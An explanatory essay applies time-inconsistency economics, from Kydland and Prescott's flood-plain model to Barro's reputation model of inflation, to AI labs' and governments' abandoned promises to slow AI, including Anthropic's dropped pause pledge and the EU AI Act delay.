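# Why promises to slow AI are abandoned: rules, discretion and time inconsistency without present bias

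## What is a broken promise to slow AI, and which two explanations compete?

A promise to slow AI is a commitment by a company or government to halt, delay or restrict the development or release of AI systems on a fixed date or when a stated danger appears. Some prominent promises were abandoned before the time came to keep them. Economists have studied the same pattern in monetary policy, taxation and flood control since the 1970s, and call it time inconsistency. Psychologists and behavioral economists offer a different explanation, present bias, which attributes the problem to how people weigh immediate sacrifices.

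Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, made such a promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous biological material, and set stricter safeguards for each level. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safeguards. The company called this pledge perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement on the British government's proposals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed. On February 24, 2026,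 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained the pledge to pause.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the higher danger levels, and it kept the safeguards it already had in place. Taking back a promise early is slightly different from failing to keep it when it falls due, but the puzzle is much the same. Anthropic still described the risks as serious and wanted the industry to guard against them, but it gave up the part of its plan that would have required the greatest sacrifice.

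Pledges like this one are conditional, so nobody knows in advance when the pause will fall due, or whether it ever will. A government more often writes a rule with a later starting date. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas where they can affect people's rights or safety. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the Council gave final approval on June 29, 2026, to a regulation that delays them by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and by two years, to August 2, 2028, for systems embedded in products. The duties do not cap anyone's training runs, and they slow AI only in the sense that a firm has more to do before it can sell a system. But, as with a pledge to pause, the important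 feature is that a burden is accepted at one date and takes effect at another, which gives everyone time to adjust.

A company that pledges to pause restrains itself, while a legislature that promises to slow AI restrains other people and feels the effects of enforcement indirectly, through complaints, lost investment or firms that turn out not to be ready.

### Plans, promises and commitments

Economists use "plan" to mean a list of what to do at each later date, and the list may contain conditions. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) brought time inconsistency into economic policy. It treats a policy as a sequence of decisions, one for each period, and adds in a note that every decision can depend on what people have observed by then. "Pause if the tests show dangerous capability, otherwise continue" is therefore a single plan. A company that continues because the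 tests showed no dangerous capability has carried out the plan, even if it looks to outsiders as though it talked about pausing and then did not.

Commitment, in the strict sense, means the ability to fix a future action now so that nobody can reconsider it later. In everyday speech, and in AI companies' usage, it means any firm promise. Anthropic wrote "we commit" throughout its 2023 policy, but the same document allowed the board of directors to approve changes after consulting a second governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that the company recorded each change in the published text before acting on it. In the strict sense, that is a promise with a notice procedure, which makes a reversal visible and perhaps embarrassing but does not prevent it.

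Very little in politics or business meets the strict definition of commitment, so it is better to treat commitment as a matter of degree. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* distinguishes a credible commitment from a mere promise by whether some institution or practice makes it hard to break. A statute is harder to undo than a company policy because several bodies must agree to amend it. But it is still not a full commitment, because no government can bind its successors to a particular course. The European institutions that wrote the August 2026 date into law were able to move it.

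A rule is a policy fixed in advance, possibly with conditions, that the policymaker must follow. Discretion is choosing at each date whatever is best from that date on. Kydland and Prescott call the result of discretion a "consistent policy," meaning that each decision is the best one available given what has already happened and given that later decisions will be made the same way. The name is confusing to newcomers because it has nothing to do with sticking to a plan.

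Discretion can favor caution. On November 30, 2026, nine months after the pledge was dropped, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described the decision as proactive and not prompted by any incident, and that the company may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The slowdown is real and, by Amodei's account, costly, but it is still discretionary because the company will decide in January based on what looks best then.

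Amodei wants rules as well. He proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company hopes to formalize its voluntary steps over time. Until it does, it can end them whenever it judges that best.

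A plan is time inconsistent if it is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Money and Banking uses the example of ransom. A government announces that it will never pay kidnappers, in order to discourage kidnapping. If someone takes a hostage anyway, the announcement can no longer prevent that abduction, and paying may bring the hostage home. The government knew from the start that this could happen and that it would then want to pay, so nothing unforeseen has happened.

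### Why impatience alone does not break a promise

Ordinary impatience, or caring too little about the future, cannot explain why companies and governments promise to slow AI and then break the promise, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that a company is considering a pause five years from now. The pause will cost 100 when it comes and bring a benefit of 150 two years after that. The company values anything in the future at 10 percent less for each year of delay, or in other words multiplies it by 0.9 per year. Economists call this exponential discounting. In year five the benefit is worth 150 × 0.9² = 121.5, the cost is 100, and the pause is worth having by a margin of 21.5. Seen from today, both figures are five years further away, so both shrink by the same factor, 0.9⁵ or about 0.59:

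0.59 × (121.5 − 100) = 12.7

The margin is smaller today than it will be in year five, but it is positive at both dates. Whatever the numbers, its sign is the same at both dates. If *B* and *C* are the benefit and the cost as valued on the day of the pause, and δ (a number between 0 and 1) is the yearly discount factor, then the net gain as valued *k* years earlier is δ^*k* × (*B* − *C*). Since δ^*k* is always positive, it can shrink the difference without changing its sign.

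A much more impatient company, one that multiplies values by 0.7 for each year of delay, would value the benefit at only 73.5 in year five and would refuse the pause. It would also refuse today, when the net figure is about −4.5. Because it has no reason to want the pause at any date, it would never sincerely promise one. Strong impatience therefore cannot explain why a company makes a promise in good faith and later abandons it.

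The calculation assumes that nobody else's behavior depends on what the company plans to do. It also assumes that the company applies the same yearly factor to every delay, whether the delay starts today or in five years. Finally, it assumes that the cost and the benefit turn out exactly as the company expected. If this last assumption holds and the company's aims stay the same, a good plan can turn into a bad one along the way only if one of the first two assumptions fails. The two explanations of broken promises each start from one of these failures.

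### Other people, or the pull of the present

The first explanation, the expectations account, comes from Kydland and Prescott. A promise is often valuable partly because other people act early, expecting it to be kept. A lab that pledges to pause may persuade competitors to adopt similar policies, and a government that announces a strict rule may get firms to invest in safety early. Once they have done so, that part of the benefit remains even if the pause or the rule never takes effect. Suppose that 40 of the 121.5 in the example came from such early reactions. By year five, only 81.5 still depends on the company pausing, less than the 100 it would lose by doing so, and even a patient, clear-sighted company will call the pause off. The background paper to the 2004 Nobel prize in economics, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that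 the result needs neither a conflict of aims between government and citizens nor an unforeseen shock, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it appears even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott insist that the poor outcome "is not due to myopia," because their policymaker takes the entire future into account at every step.

In the present-bias account, people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, on top of any steady yearly discount. Kydland and Prescott leave out this weakness. Five years ahead, the cost and benefit of a pause are both distant, so neither gets the extra weight and the pause looks worthwhile. When the day comes, the cost is immediate but the benefit is still two years away. If a cost of 100 then feels like 130, it exceeds the benefit's discounted value of 121.5, and the company puts the pause off. This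 can happen even if nobody else has heard of the promise, just as people break private resolutions about diet or saving.

The two explanations differ most clearly in whether other people's reactions matter. A promise that nobody else knows about or reacts to can fail through present bias, but not in the way Kydland and Prescott describe. Their problem can still affect a decision-maker who has perfect self-control and so is safe from present bias. Public promises about AI tend to be ones that could fail in either way, because they have an audience and the sacrifice they require comes all at once.

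### When the world changes instead

Many promises end for reasons that neither explanation covers, the simplest being new information. If a pause turns out to cost 140 instead of 100, calling it off may be a sensible response to a fact that nobody had. Anthropic's stated reason in 2026 was partly of this kind. It had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had anticipated, so tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the official reason for the European delay was to give policymakers more time to prepare the standards and guidelines that firms would need in order to comply. The late standards may not have been new information, however, since a legislature can anticipate a deadline.

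One way to tell news from time inconsistency is to imagine asking the promiser about the event at the start. If the event is news, someone who promised in good faith would have written an exception for it, so the later change of course completes an incomplete plan. If the problem is time inconsistency, the promiser would have refused the exception. The government that announced it would never pay ransom had already thought about hostages, and it would have made paying impossible if it could. Kydland and Prescott later restated their result for problems with no uncertainty. If the problem is solved again after the first period, taking past decisions as given, the best plan for the remaining time differs from the original one.

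Pressure from rivals is a harder case, and probably the most important one for AI. Williams and Freund identify it as Anthropic's main justification: a developer that slows down alone falls behind, and less careful developers take the lead. Semafor relays an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." This is a collective action problem, in which several parties at one date would each accept a restriction that bound everyone, but none wants to accept it alone. Time inconsistency instead involves a single party at several dates. If pausing alone was a bad choice in 2026 only because others would continue, it was also a bad choice in 2023, on the same assumption about the others. The company may have changed its estimate of how the others would behave, but that change would again count as news.

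A developer that uses an exception written into its promise is still following its plan. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, as Williams and Freund describe it, went much further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Removing the pledge altogether changed the plan, so it needs a separate explanation.

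A change of leadership can also end a promise. When a newly elected government with different aims reverses its predecessor's promise, the reversal reflects a disagreement between the two governments, and each may be consistent with itself.

In practice these causes overlap, especially where rivals are involved. In the AI cases, competitors are both a source of pressure and part of the audience for a pledge, because Anthropic had hoped from the beginning that its policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones. Suppose a company expected all along that its rivals would keep racing, and made its pledge mainly to influence what they and governments did in the meantime. If it later withdrew the pledge and cited competition, it would appear to be responding to rivals, but the cause would be the one Kydland and Prescott identified. The company could make the same public statement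 under either explanation, so the stated reason for a withdrawal cannot establish which one is right.

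## Why would a fully rational government abandon its own best plan?

Kydland and Prescott set aside most of the usual explanations for bad policy by assuming a government that pursues one fixed objective, on which everyone agrees, and knows the size and timing of its actions' effects. They had originally hoped to show that such a government could plan with optimal control theory, a mathematical method that chooses the best action at each moment given the current state of the system. They noticed that the method produced second-rate results but at first thought this a minor problem. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims helped change their minds, and they concluded that the method could not work for economic policy when people have rational expectations, that is, when they forecast policy without systematic error.

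### A model with two periods

In each of two periods the government sets a policy, π₁ and then π₂, and private people or firms make a decision, x₁ and then x₂. A single number, S, measures how well society does, and it can depend on all four:

S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂)

The private decisions depend on policy in this way:

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

The unusual variable in the equation for x₁ is π₂. People choose x₁ before the government carries out π₂, so they respond to the π₂ they expect. Because the model has no uncertainty and people forecast correctly, Kydland and Prescott use the actual policy in place of the expected one.

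Suppose that the government has discretion and waits until the second period to choose π₂. By then x₁ and π₁ are in the past. A small increase in π₂ can change S directly, and it can change S by altering x₂. The government has found its best choice when these two effects add up to zero:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

Here ∂S/∂π₂ is the rate at which S changes as π₂ increases, with everything else held constant. The other derivatives are defined the same way.

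Now suppose that the government can fix π₂ at the start, before anyone has chosen x₁. A small increase in π₂ still has the same two effects, but it also changes x₁, because people see it coming. The change in x₁ affects S directly and also through x₂, which depends partly on x₁. The condition for the best plan is therefore longer:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

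Everything after the second plus sign is new. It is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision, multiplied by what that decision is worth to society. Under the best plan the three parts add up to zero, so if the new part is positive, the first two must add up to an equally large negative number. In the second period the new part no longer counts, because x₁ has already happened. Only the negative sum remains, so the government can raise S by moving π₂ away from the plan. At the margin, its gain from doing so equals the early benefit the plan was meant to secure.

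The problem disappears in two cases. In the first, ∂X₁/∂π₂ is zero, so the later policy does not affect what people do beforehand. In the second, the expression in square brackets is zero, so society neither gains nor loses when the policy slightly shifts early decisions. This can happen when people are already choosing what is best for society. In all other cases, the plan that is best at the start differs from the policy the government will want to carry out later.

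### Houses on the flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's first example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build. But if houses are built there, the best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People who expect protection will build, and the Army Corps of Engineers will then protect them.

Suppose 100 households would each gain $300,000 from living on the floodplain, or $30 million in total. Without levees, floods would cost them a total of $80 million. Levees would prevent all of the damage and cost taxpayers across the country $50 million.

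| Outcome | Households' gain ($ million) | Society's gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No houses, no levees | 0 | 0 |
| Houses and levees | 30 | −20 |
| Houses, no levees | −50 | −50 |

The government's best plan is never to build levees. If the households believe it will keep to this plan, they stay away, and society avoids any loss. But once the houses are there, spending $50 million on levees prevents $80 million of damage, so refusing to build them would leave society $30 million worse off. The households know this, so they build their houses, and society loses $20 million.

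The figures correspond to the terms of the longer equation, although the choice here is all or nothing rather than a small adjustment. Once the houses are built, levees bring a net gain of $30 million, and a government with discretion has to consider only that gain. A government planning in advance must also count the $50 million loss from drawing households onto the plain. The full effect of a policy of building levees is therefore 30 − 50, or −$20 million.

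A single household could not get levees built just by moving in. Each house faces flood damage of $0.8 million, so levees costing $50 million are worth building only if at least 63 households move in. Someone who expected to be the only settler would stay away. Kydland and Prescott allow for this when they write that the rational agent considers what will happen if "he and others" build there. Under discretion, the whole group can settle because they expect the government to protect them, but only if each household also expects enough others to come.

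A law against building on the plain would solve the problem without any promise about levees, because it would control the households' decision directly. The government needs households to believe its promise only because it is trying to influence that decision through their expectations.

Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, replace the levees with disaster relief. The government warns that flood victims will be on their own, people build anyway, and after a flood the public demands that the government compensate them. This outcome is worse than the original in one respect, because the money arrives after the water has destroyed the homes. Buol and Vaughan call the bailout "time-inconsistent", but in Kydland and Prescott's terms it is the consistent policy, because it is the best choice once the homes have flooded. The inconsistent plan is the promise to refuse help.

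### Patents and the capital levy

Patents raise the same problem, but governments already handle them largely by rule. A patent encourages invention by giving the inventor a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the monopoly only keeps its price high and its use low, so the efficient policy is then to cancel the patent. Few people would recommend this, because they can see that it would discourage later inventions. Economists ask instead how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the harm to consumers. Kydland and Prescott used this example to argue that governments should choose their other economic policies the same way, by comparing the effects of whole rules.

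Taxes on capital provide a clearer test, because the government and the public can have exactly the same aims. The standard model comes from Fischer (1980), *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*. Chari (1988), *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, works through a simple version. Identical households start with some goods, which they can consume at once or save, and savings grow before the second stage. The households then also work, and the government must raise a fixed amount by taxing capital and labor. The government's only aim is to make the households as well off as possible. It would like to keep the tax on labor low because that tax discourages work.

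Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each household starts with 100 units, that every unit saved grows to 1.25, and that the government needs 150 units per household. If the government can bind itself, it sets the capital tax at 20 percent. Savers then keep 1 unit for each unit saved, which in Chari's model is just enough to make households save everything. Savings grow to 125, the capital tax raises 25, and a labor tax raises the other 125.

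Once households have saved, the government can do better than its plan. If it takes all 125 units of capital, it needs only 25 from labor. The higher capital tax cannot discourage saving that has already happened, and the lower labor tax encourages households to work. A government that cares only about their welfare will therefore break its promise. But households that foresee this save nothing, and the government has to raise all 150 units from labor. They consume the same 100 units from their original goods as they would have under the 20 percent tax, but pay 25 more in labor tax. Each household is too small to affect the tax rate, so none has a reason to save in order to lower it.

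Fischer's problem disappears if the government can use taxes that leave people's choices unchanged, such as a fixed sum per person. The government can then raise what it needs without discouraging saving or work, so it has no reason to seize capital later. The lecture notes *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency* start with such an economy, then turn to taxes on capital and labor, first with a way to bind the government and then without one. Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, states the result more generally. A government that can reach the best outcome that technology and resources allow will carry out its plan consistently. But fixed-sum taxes do not always make that outcome possible, so they do not always solve the problem.

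Kydland and Prescott saw an example of this problem in the American oil industry of the 1970s. Supporters of a tax on oil companies' "excessive" profits argued that it could not affect decisions the companies had already made. Kydland and Prescott agreed but replied that companies expecting such treatment would invest less in future supplies. They suspected that fear of price controls was already holding back investment in new sources of oil, though they offered no measurements.

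In 1978 the economist Guillermo Calvo extended the argument to money. Inflation reduces what cash will buy, so it works as a tax on people who hold cash. A government wants people to expect low inflation, because they will then hold more money, which makes buying and selling easier. But once people have chosen to hold that money, the government can tax it through unexpected inflation. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations and the Feasibility and Desirability of Stabilization*, describe Calvo's work as an analysis of optimal taxation, unlike their own better-known model of inflation and unemployment. Calvo also supplied the term "time inconsistency". The 1977 paper never used it, as Natividad-Carlos (2016) points out in *Time inconsistency*.

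### Why foresight does not help

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker already considers the entire future, so thinking further ahead would not help the government in these examples. The policymaker ignores how expecting a policy changes what people do before it arrives. An official who plans a hundred years ahead still decides about levees after the households have moved in.

Kydland and Prescott trace the problem to the fact that nothing makes future policymakers consider how their decisions affect what people do today. The future policymaker may be the same person who made the plan. She may have understood the problem from the beginning and regret that the houses were built, but letting them flood will not undo that.

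They also explain the problem by contrasting a game against nature with a game against rational economic agents. In a game against nature, what happens now depends on the present state of the system and on what the planner has done so far. An engineer who manages a river can choose the best action each day because the water level does not depend on what she is expected to do tomorrow. The households beside the river do form expectations about what she will do, so the flood-plain problem contains both kinds of game. Optimal control theory suits only the game against nature.

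Kydland and Prescott tested the consequences in a computer model of an investment tax credit, which lowers a firm's tax bill when it invests. The government in the model estimates how firms invest and designs the best credit, assuming their behavior will stay the same. Firms then adjust to the new credit, economists revise their estimates, and the government designs the credit again. In one run, the economy's performance improved in the first two rounds but worsened after the third. The process settled on a policy that was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. The loss was about the same as if the economy had missed its targets by 10 percent on average. In another run, the process never settled, and the fluctuations grew with every round.

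Whenever the process did settle, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. Their calculations used assumed values, and they acknowledged that their models were far from a tested theory of the business cycle. The results show that discretion can do serious harm in an economy of this kind, but not how much harm it did in the United States.

### The conditions for a reversal

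The examples share four conditions:

1. Other people act before the policymaker does.
2. What they do depends on the policy they expect.
3. They cannot cheaply undo it once they learn the actual policy.
4. The policymaker is free to choose again after they have acted.

The equation also requires that the early actions affect the policymaker's objective and differ from what the policymaker would have chosen.

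Changing the flood-plain example shows why each condition matters. If households waited to see whether the government built levees, the government could refuse and they would stay away. If they would live by the river whatever the government did, a promise not to build levees could not deter them, and the best plan would have included levees from the start. If they lived in mobile homes, a refusal to build levees would do little harm because they could easily leave. And if the government had no power to build levees after the houses went up, its wish to do so would make no difference.

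For the second condition, Kydland and Prescott require only that people know something about how policymakers respond to changing circumstances, not that they have perfect foresight. A household that has noticed governments tend to protect towns knows enough, even if it does not know when the levees will be built or how high they will be.

A house or a factory can commit its owner for decades, but Calvo's example shows that time inconsistency can arise without physical investment. Tesfatsion notes that Calvo's model has no capital or other stock carried over from one period to the next. People only need to be holding money when the surprise comes. Similarly, a company that had spent money preparing for an AI rule could not recover that money if the government dropped the rule the next day, even if the company could reverse its other preparations.

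A rule is meant to remove the fourth condition. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years, which would make it almost impossible to fit policy to current circumstances.

### Is the argument invalid?

José Encarnación, an economist at the University of the Philippines, called the case for rules over discretion invalid in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Plans* (Encarnacion 1985). He also pointed to a simple solution for an older problem posed by the economist Robert Strotz, in which present bias upsets a person's plan for how much to consume over time. *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem* sets out this remedy, in which the person replaces the biased weights at the start with exponential discounting. This may help someone planning alone, but it does nothing for the government beside the flood plain,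 which reverses its plan because the households have already built, not because its preferences changed.

*Optimal Government Policy* (1991), a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, makes a more detailed objection, first arguing that the equation for x₁ reverses cause and effect because a policy carried out in the second period cannot influence a decision made in the first. Kydland and Prescott's notation does invite this complaint, but replacing π₂ with the policy people expect resolves it. When the government can bind itself, fixing the policy also fixes the expectation, whereas under discretion the expectation is already settled by the time the government acts. The two conditions derived above describe these two situations.

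The thesis also argues that Kydland and Prescott compare two different economies, one in which the government chooses its policy knowing that households will respond to it, and another in which it takes their decisions as given. Each government does the best it can under its own constraints, so on this view neither has abandoned an optimal plan. A government that announces one policy and carries out another is cheating, and it could have known from the beginning that it would do so. Natividad-Carlos reaches a similar conclusion and calls "time inconsistency" a misnomer, because the policymaker faces different constraints in each case.

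The constraints do differ, but this does not refute the argument. Tesfatsion explains time inconsistency by this very change. Once private agents have carried out their decisions, the government faces a different problem. On the flood plain, the people, the river and the government's aims all stay the same. Only the houses are new, and people built them partly because of how they expected the government to act.

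In *The Source of Time Inconsistency in Optimal Plans*, Encarnación held that Kydland and Prescott's demonstration and Calvo's were invalid, but he called their conclusion correct because the later problem always drops some condition that the original plan had to satisfy. In the flood-plain case, the original plan had to give households a reason to stay away, and a government choosing after they have built no longer has to meet that requirement. Kydland and Prescott reported in 1980 the similar result that the usual method of planning step by step works again if later policy has to justify the decisions people have already made.

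The objection exposes a weakness in the advice to follow rules. The thesis is right that a government with no means of binding itself may already be doing the best it can, and telling it to follow the better plan is of little use. Kydland and Prescott show how much such a government would gain if it could commit itself, but deciding to follow a rule does not commit it, because households will still consider what the government would do if they built.

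## If others foresee the reversal, why is the promise made or believed?

In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, households expect the government to build levees, so they do not believe an announcement that it won't. If competitors and investors reasoned the same way about a pledge to slow AI, the pledge would have no effect even when it was announced, and nobody would feel let down when it lapsed. Kydland and Prescott's argument explains why a good plan may be impossible to carry out, but not why people would believe a promise, act on it and then see it broken.

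The Cape Town thesis *Optimal Government Policy* shows the difficulty by considering how people might respond to an announcement. If they believe whatever the government tells them, it can deceive them. But if they have rational expectations, they believe only announcements that the government will have a reason to honor, so the government will keep any promise they believe.

### Inflation that surprises nobody

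Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked through the problem for a central bank. In each period people first form an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and use it when they agree on wages and loans. The bank then chooses actual inflation, π. Society's loss for the period is

½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. When prices rise more than people expected, firms hire more workers and the government's debts shrink in real value. Barro and Gordon estimated that, with about $1 trillion of American public debt outstanding in 1981, one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, which raised only about $8 billion that year by creating money. The weights on the two terms are *a* and *b*.

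The central bank in this model has the same aims as the public. Surprise inflation helps society as a whole by raising employment, which income taxes and unemployment insurance keep lower than everyone would like. Barro and Gordon were less sure about the harm from inflation, and admitted that economists had no very convincing account of why it is so great.

Suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, with inflation in percent. Expectations are already fixed when the bank acts. One more point of inflation then brings a benefit of 4 and does harm equal to the current inflation rate, so the bank raises inflation to 4 percent whatever people expected.

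| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be zero. If people believed a promise of zero, the bank could do better by breaking it, with a loss of −8, which is a gain of 8. But people can do the same calculation, so they expect 4 percent inflation. They get 4 percent, and society bears a loss of 8 because inflation that people expect brings none of the gain from a surprise.

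The last row shows why the bank does better to deliver the 4 percent inflation people expect than to keep a promise of zero. If it delivers zero, wages and interest rates turn out too high for the actual price level, and the loss rises to 16. Announcing zero inflation changes nothing in this model, because people ignore the announcement and the bank does not carry it out.

### What a reputation can enforce

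A central bank makes the same decision repeatedly, so it might keep its word today to be believed tomorrow. Barro and Gordon assume that people trust the announced inflation rate as long as the last period's inflation was what they expected. If the bank surprises them, they expect 4 percent inflation for one period. The bank then delivers 4 percent, as they expected, and they trust it again.

How strongly that penalty deters the bank depends on its discount factor, *q*, the value it places today on a gain or loss of 1 in the next period. Suppose *q* is 0.9. If the bank breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 8 at once and loses 8 in the next period, a loss worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 today. Because 7.2 is less than 8, the bank would break the promise, so people never believe it.

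They can believe a less ambitious promise. If the bank announces a rate π, a surprise gains it

½a(b/a − π)²

and one period of lost trust costs it

q × ½a[(b/a)² − π²]

As the promised rate rises from zero, the gain at first falls faster than the cost. The two are equal when

π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With the numbers above, the lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is 4 × 0.1/1.9, or about 0.21 percent. At that rate, society's loss is about 0.02 per period instead of 8. A bank with a discount factor of 0.5 could not credibly promise less than 1.33 percent. Steady impatience still does not make the bank reverse its decision, but it limits which promises people can believe.

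The result depends heavily on how long people withhold their trust. If they withheld it for two periods, the penalty for breaking a promise of zero inflation would be 8 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 13.7, and even that promise would be credible. In this model a longer penalty does no harm, because the bank keeps its promise and people never have to impose the penalty. Barro and Gordon conceded that they had no satisfactory way to tell which penalty people would settle on.

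Under the one-period penalty, the bank can sustain any rate from 0.21 to 4 percent if everyone expects it, so the penalty alone doesn't determine which rate people should expect. By announcing a rate, the bank can show everyone which one to hold it to. Even a bank whose incentives are fully known therefore has a reason to make a promise.

The arrangement fails if its end date is known. In the last period the bank has no future trust to protect, so it chooses 4 percent and people expect it. In the period before that, the bank knows people will expect 4 percent next time whatever it does, so it again has no trust to protect. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end does less damage. If each period has a 10 percent chance of being the bank's last, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the lowest credible rate rises from 0.21 to about 0.42 percent.

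Reputation can therefore make a promise worth believing, but it does not yet explain why a promise would be broken, because the bank that announces 0.21 percent delivers 0.21 percent every period.

### Believed for years, then broken

In *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), Backus and Driffill dropped the assumption that people know what sort of government they face. They borrowed an analysis of reputation by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. In *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986), Barro developed the idea in the inflation model described above.

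In Barro's model, the public faces one of two kinds of policymaker. A committed policymaker can bind himself and always delivers zero inflation. An uncommitted one has the same aims but makes a new choice each year. People can tell them apart only by what they do. The policymaker serves a term of known length, which in the earlier model would have made every promise worthless.

Suppose the term is ten years, the interest rate is 10 percent, and one policymaker in ten is committed. An uncommitted policymaker who breaks the promise this year reduces this year's loss by 8, whatever people expected. But he also reveals that he is uncommitted, so from then on people expect 4 percent inflation and the loss is 8 every year. If he waits until next year to break the promise, next year's loss is lower by 4 × (4 − πᵉ) than if he had broken it this year, where πᵉ is the inflation people expect next year.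 As long as they still expect zero, waiting reduces next year's loss by 16, or about 14.5 discounted to today. That is more than 8, so he waits.

An uncommitted policymaker who has kept the promise until the tenth year breaks it then, because he has nothing left to wait for. But uncommitted policymakers won't all wait that long. If they did, people would enter the tenth year expecting 3.6 percent inflation, a surprise would gain little, and each policymaker would want to act a year earlier. But if they all acted in the ninth year, people would believe that anyone who kept his word that year was committed, and a policymaker would gain a lot by waiting. The only stable outcome is that some break the promise while others wait, so nobody can predict what a particular policymaker will do.

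The table follows 100 policymakers, of whom 10 are committed.

| Year | Uncommitted policymakers still keeping the promise | Number who break it this year | Chance that a policymaker who has kept it so far is committed | Expected inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 90 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 7 | 90 | 40 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 50 | 27 | 17% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 23 | 15 | 30% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 55% | 1.8 |

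For six years both kinds of policymaker keep inflation at zero, as people expect. Game theorists call this pooling. Because an uncommitted policymaker would have behaved the same way, people learn nothing about which kind they have, and after six years they still think the chance that he is committed is 10 percent. They rely on the promise because they know that even an uncommitted policymaker has good reason to keep it for now.

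From the seventh year a kept promise does carry information. If α is the chance that the policymaker is committed and *p* is the chance that an uncommitted one keeps the promise this year, then Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new value after a year of zero inflation as

α / (α + (1 − α)p)

In the seventh year, 10 committed policymakers and 50 of the uncommitted ones keep their word. A policymaker who is still delivering zero inflation is therefore committed with probability 10/60, or about 17 percent.

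Expected inflation settles at 1.8 percent because, at that level, an uncommitted policymaker is indifferent between breaking the promise now and breaking it a year later. The general formula for this level is ½(1 − r)(b/a), where *r* is the interest rate. When the policymaker breaks the promise, inflation jumps to 4 percent, well above what anyone expected, and the policymaker benefits somewhat from the surprise. After that, inflation stays at 4 percent and everyone expects it.

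The basic model could not produce this pattern, in which people believe a promise completely at first and partly later, and most of the policymakers who made it eventually break it. The pattern doesn't require anyone to be irrational. The uncommitted policymaker promises zero inflation because refusing would reveal that he is uncommitted, and he benefits from the trust that committed policymakers make possible.

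### How much doubt it takes

A small chance that a policymaker is committed is enough to make the promise work for a while. If only one policymaker in a hundred were committed, the uncommitted ones would keep the promise for certain in the first two years. If six in ten were committed, the uncommitted ones would keep it until the last year. If none were, and everyone knew it, people would expect 4 percent from the start. A longer term adds years at the beginning in which uncommitted policymakers keep the promise, but doesn't change the ending. In the example, with a twenty-year term, they would begin to break it only in the seventeenth year.

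Even when a policymaker really is committed, people go on expecting 1.8 percent inflation over the last years of the term. They become more inclined to think that he is committed, but the chance that an uncommitted policymaker would inflate also rises. Each year of zero inflation against that expectation brings society a loss of 7.2, nearly as much as under discretion. Barro was puzzled that expected inflation didn't fall, and he found no tendency for it to fall with a more complicated loss function either. Backus and Driffill similarly use doubts about the government to explain why an attempt to bring inflation down may cause a recession.

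People in this model can also predict too much inflation for several years running without being irrational. Their forecasts allow for the chance of a sudden jump, and they are right on average across many policymakers. Barro compares this to a currency with a fixed exchange rate, which traders may expect to fall for years before it does.

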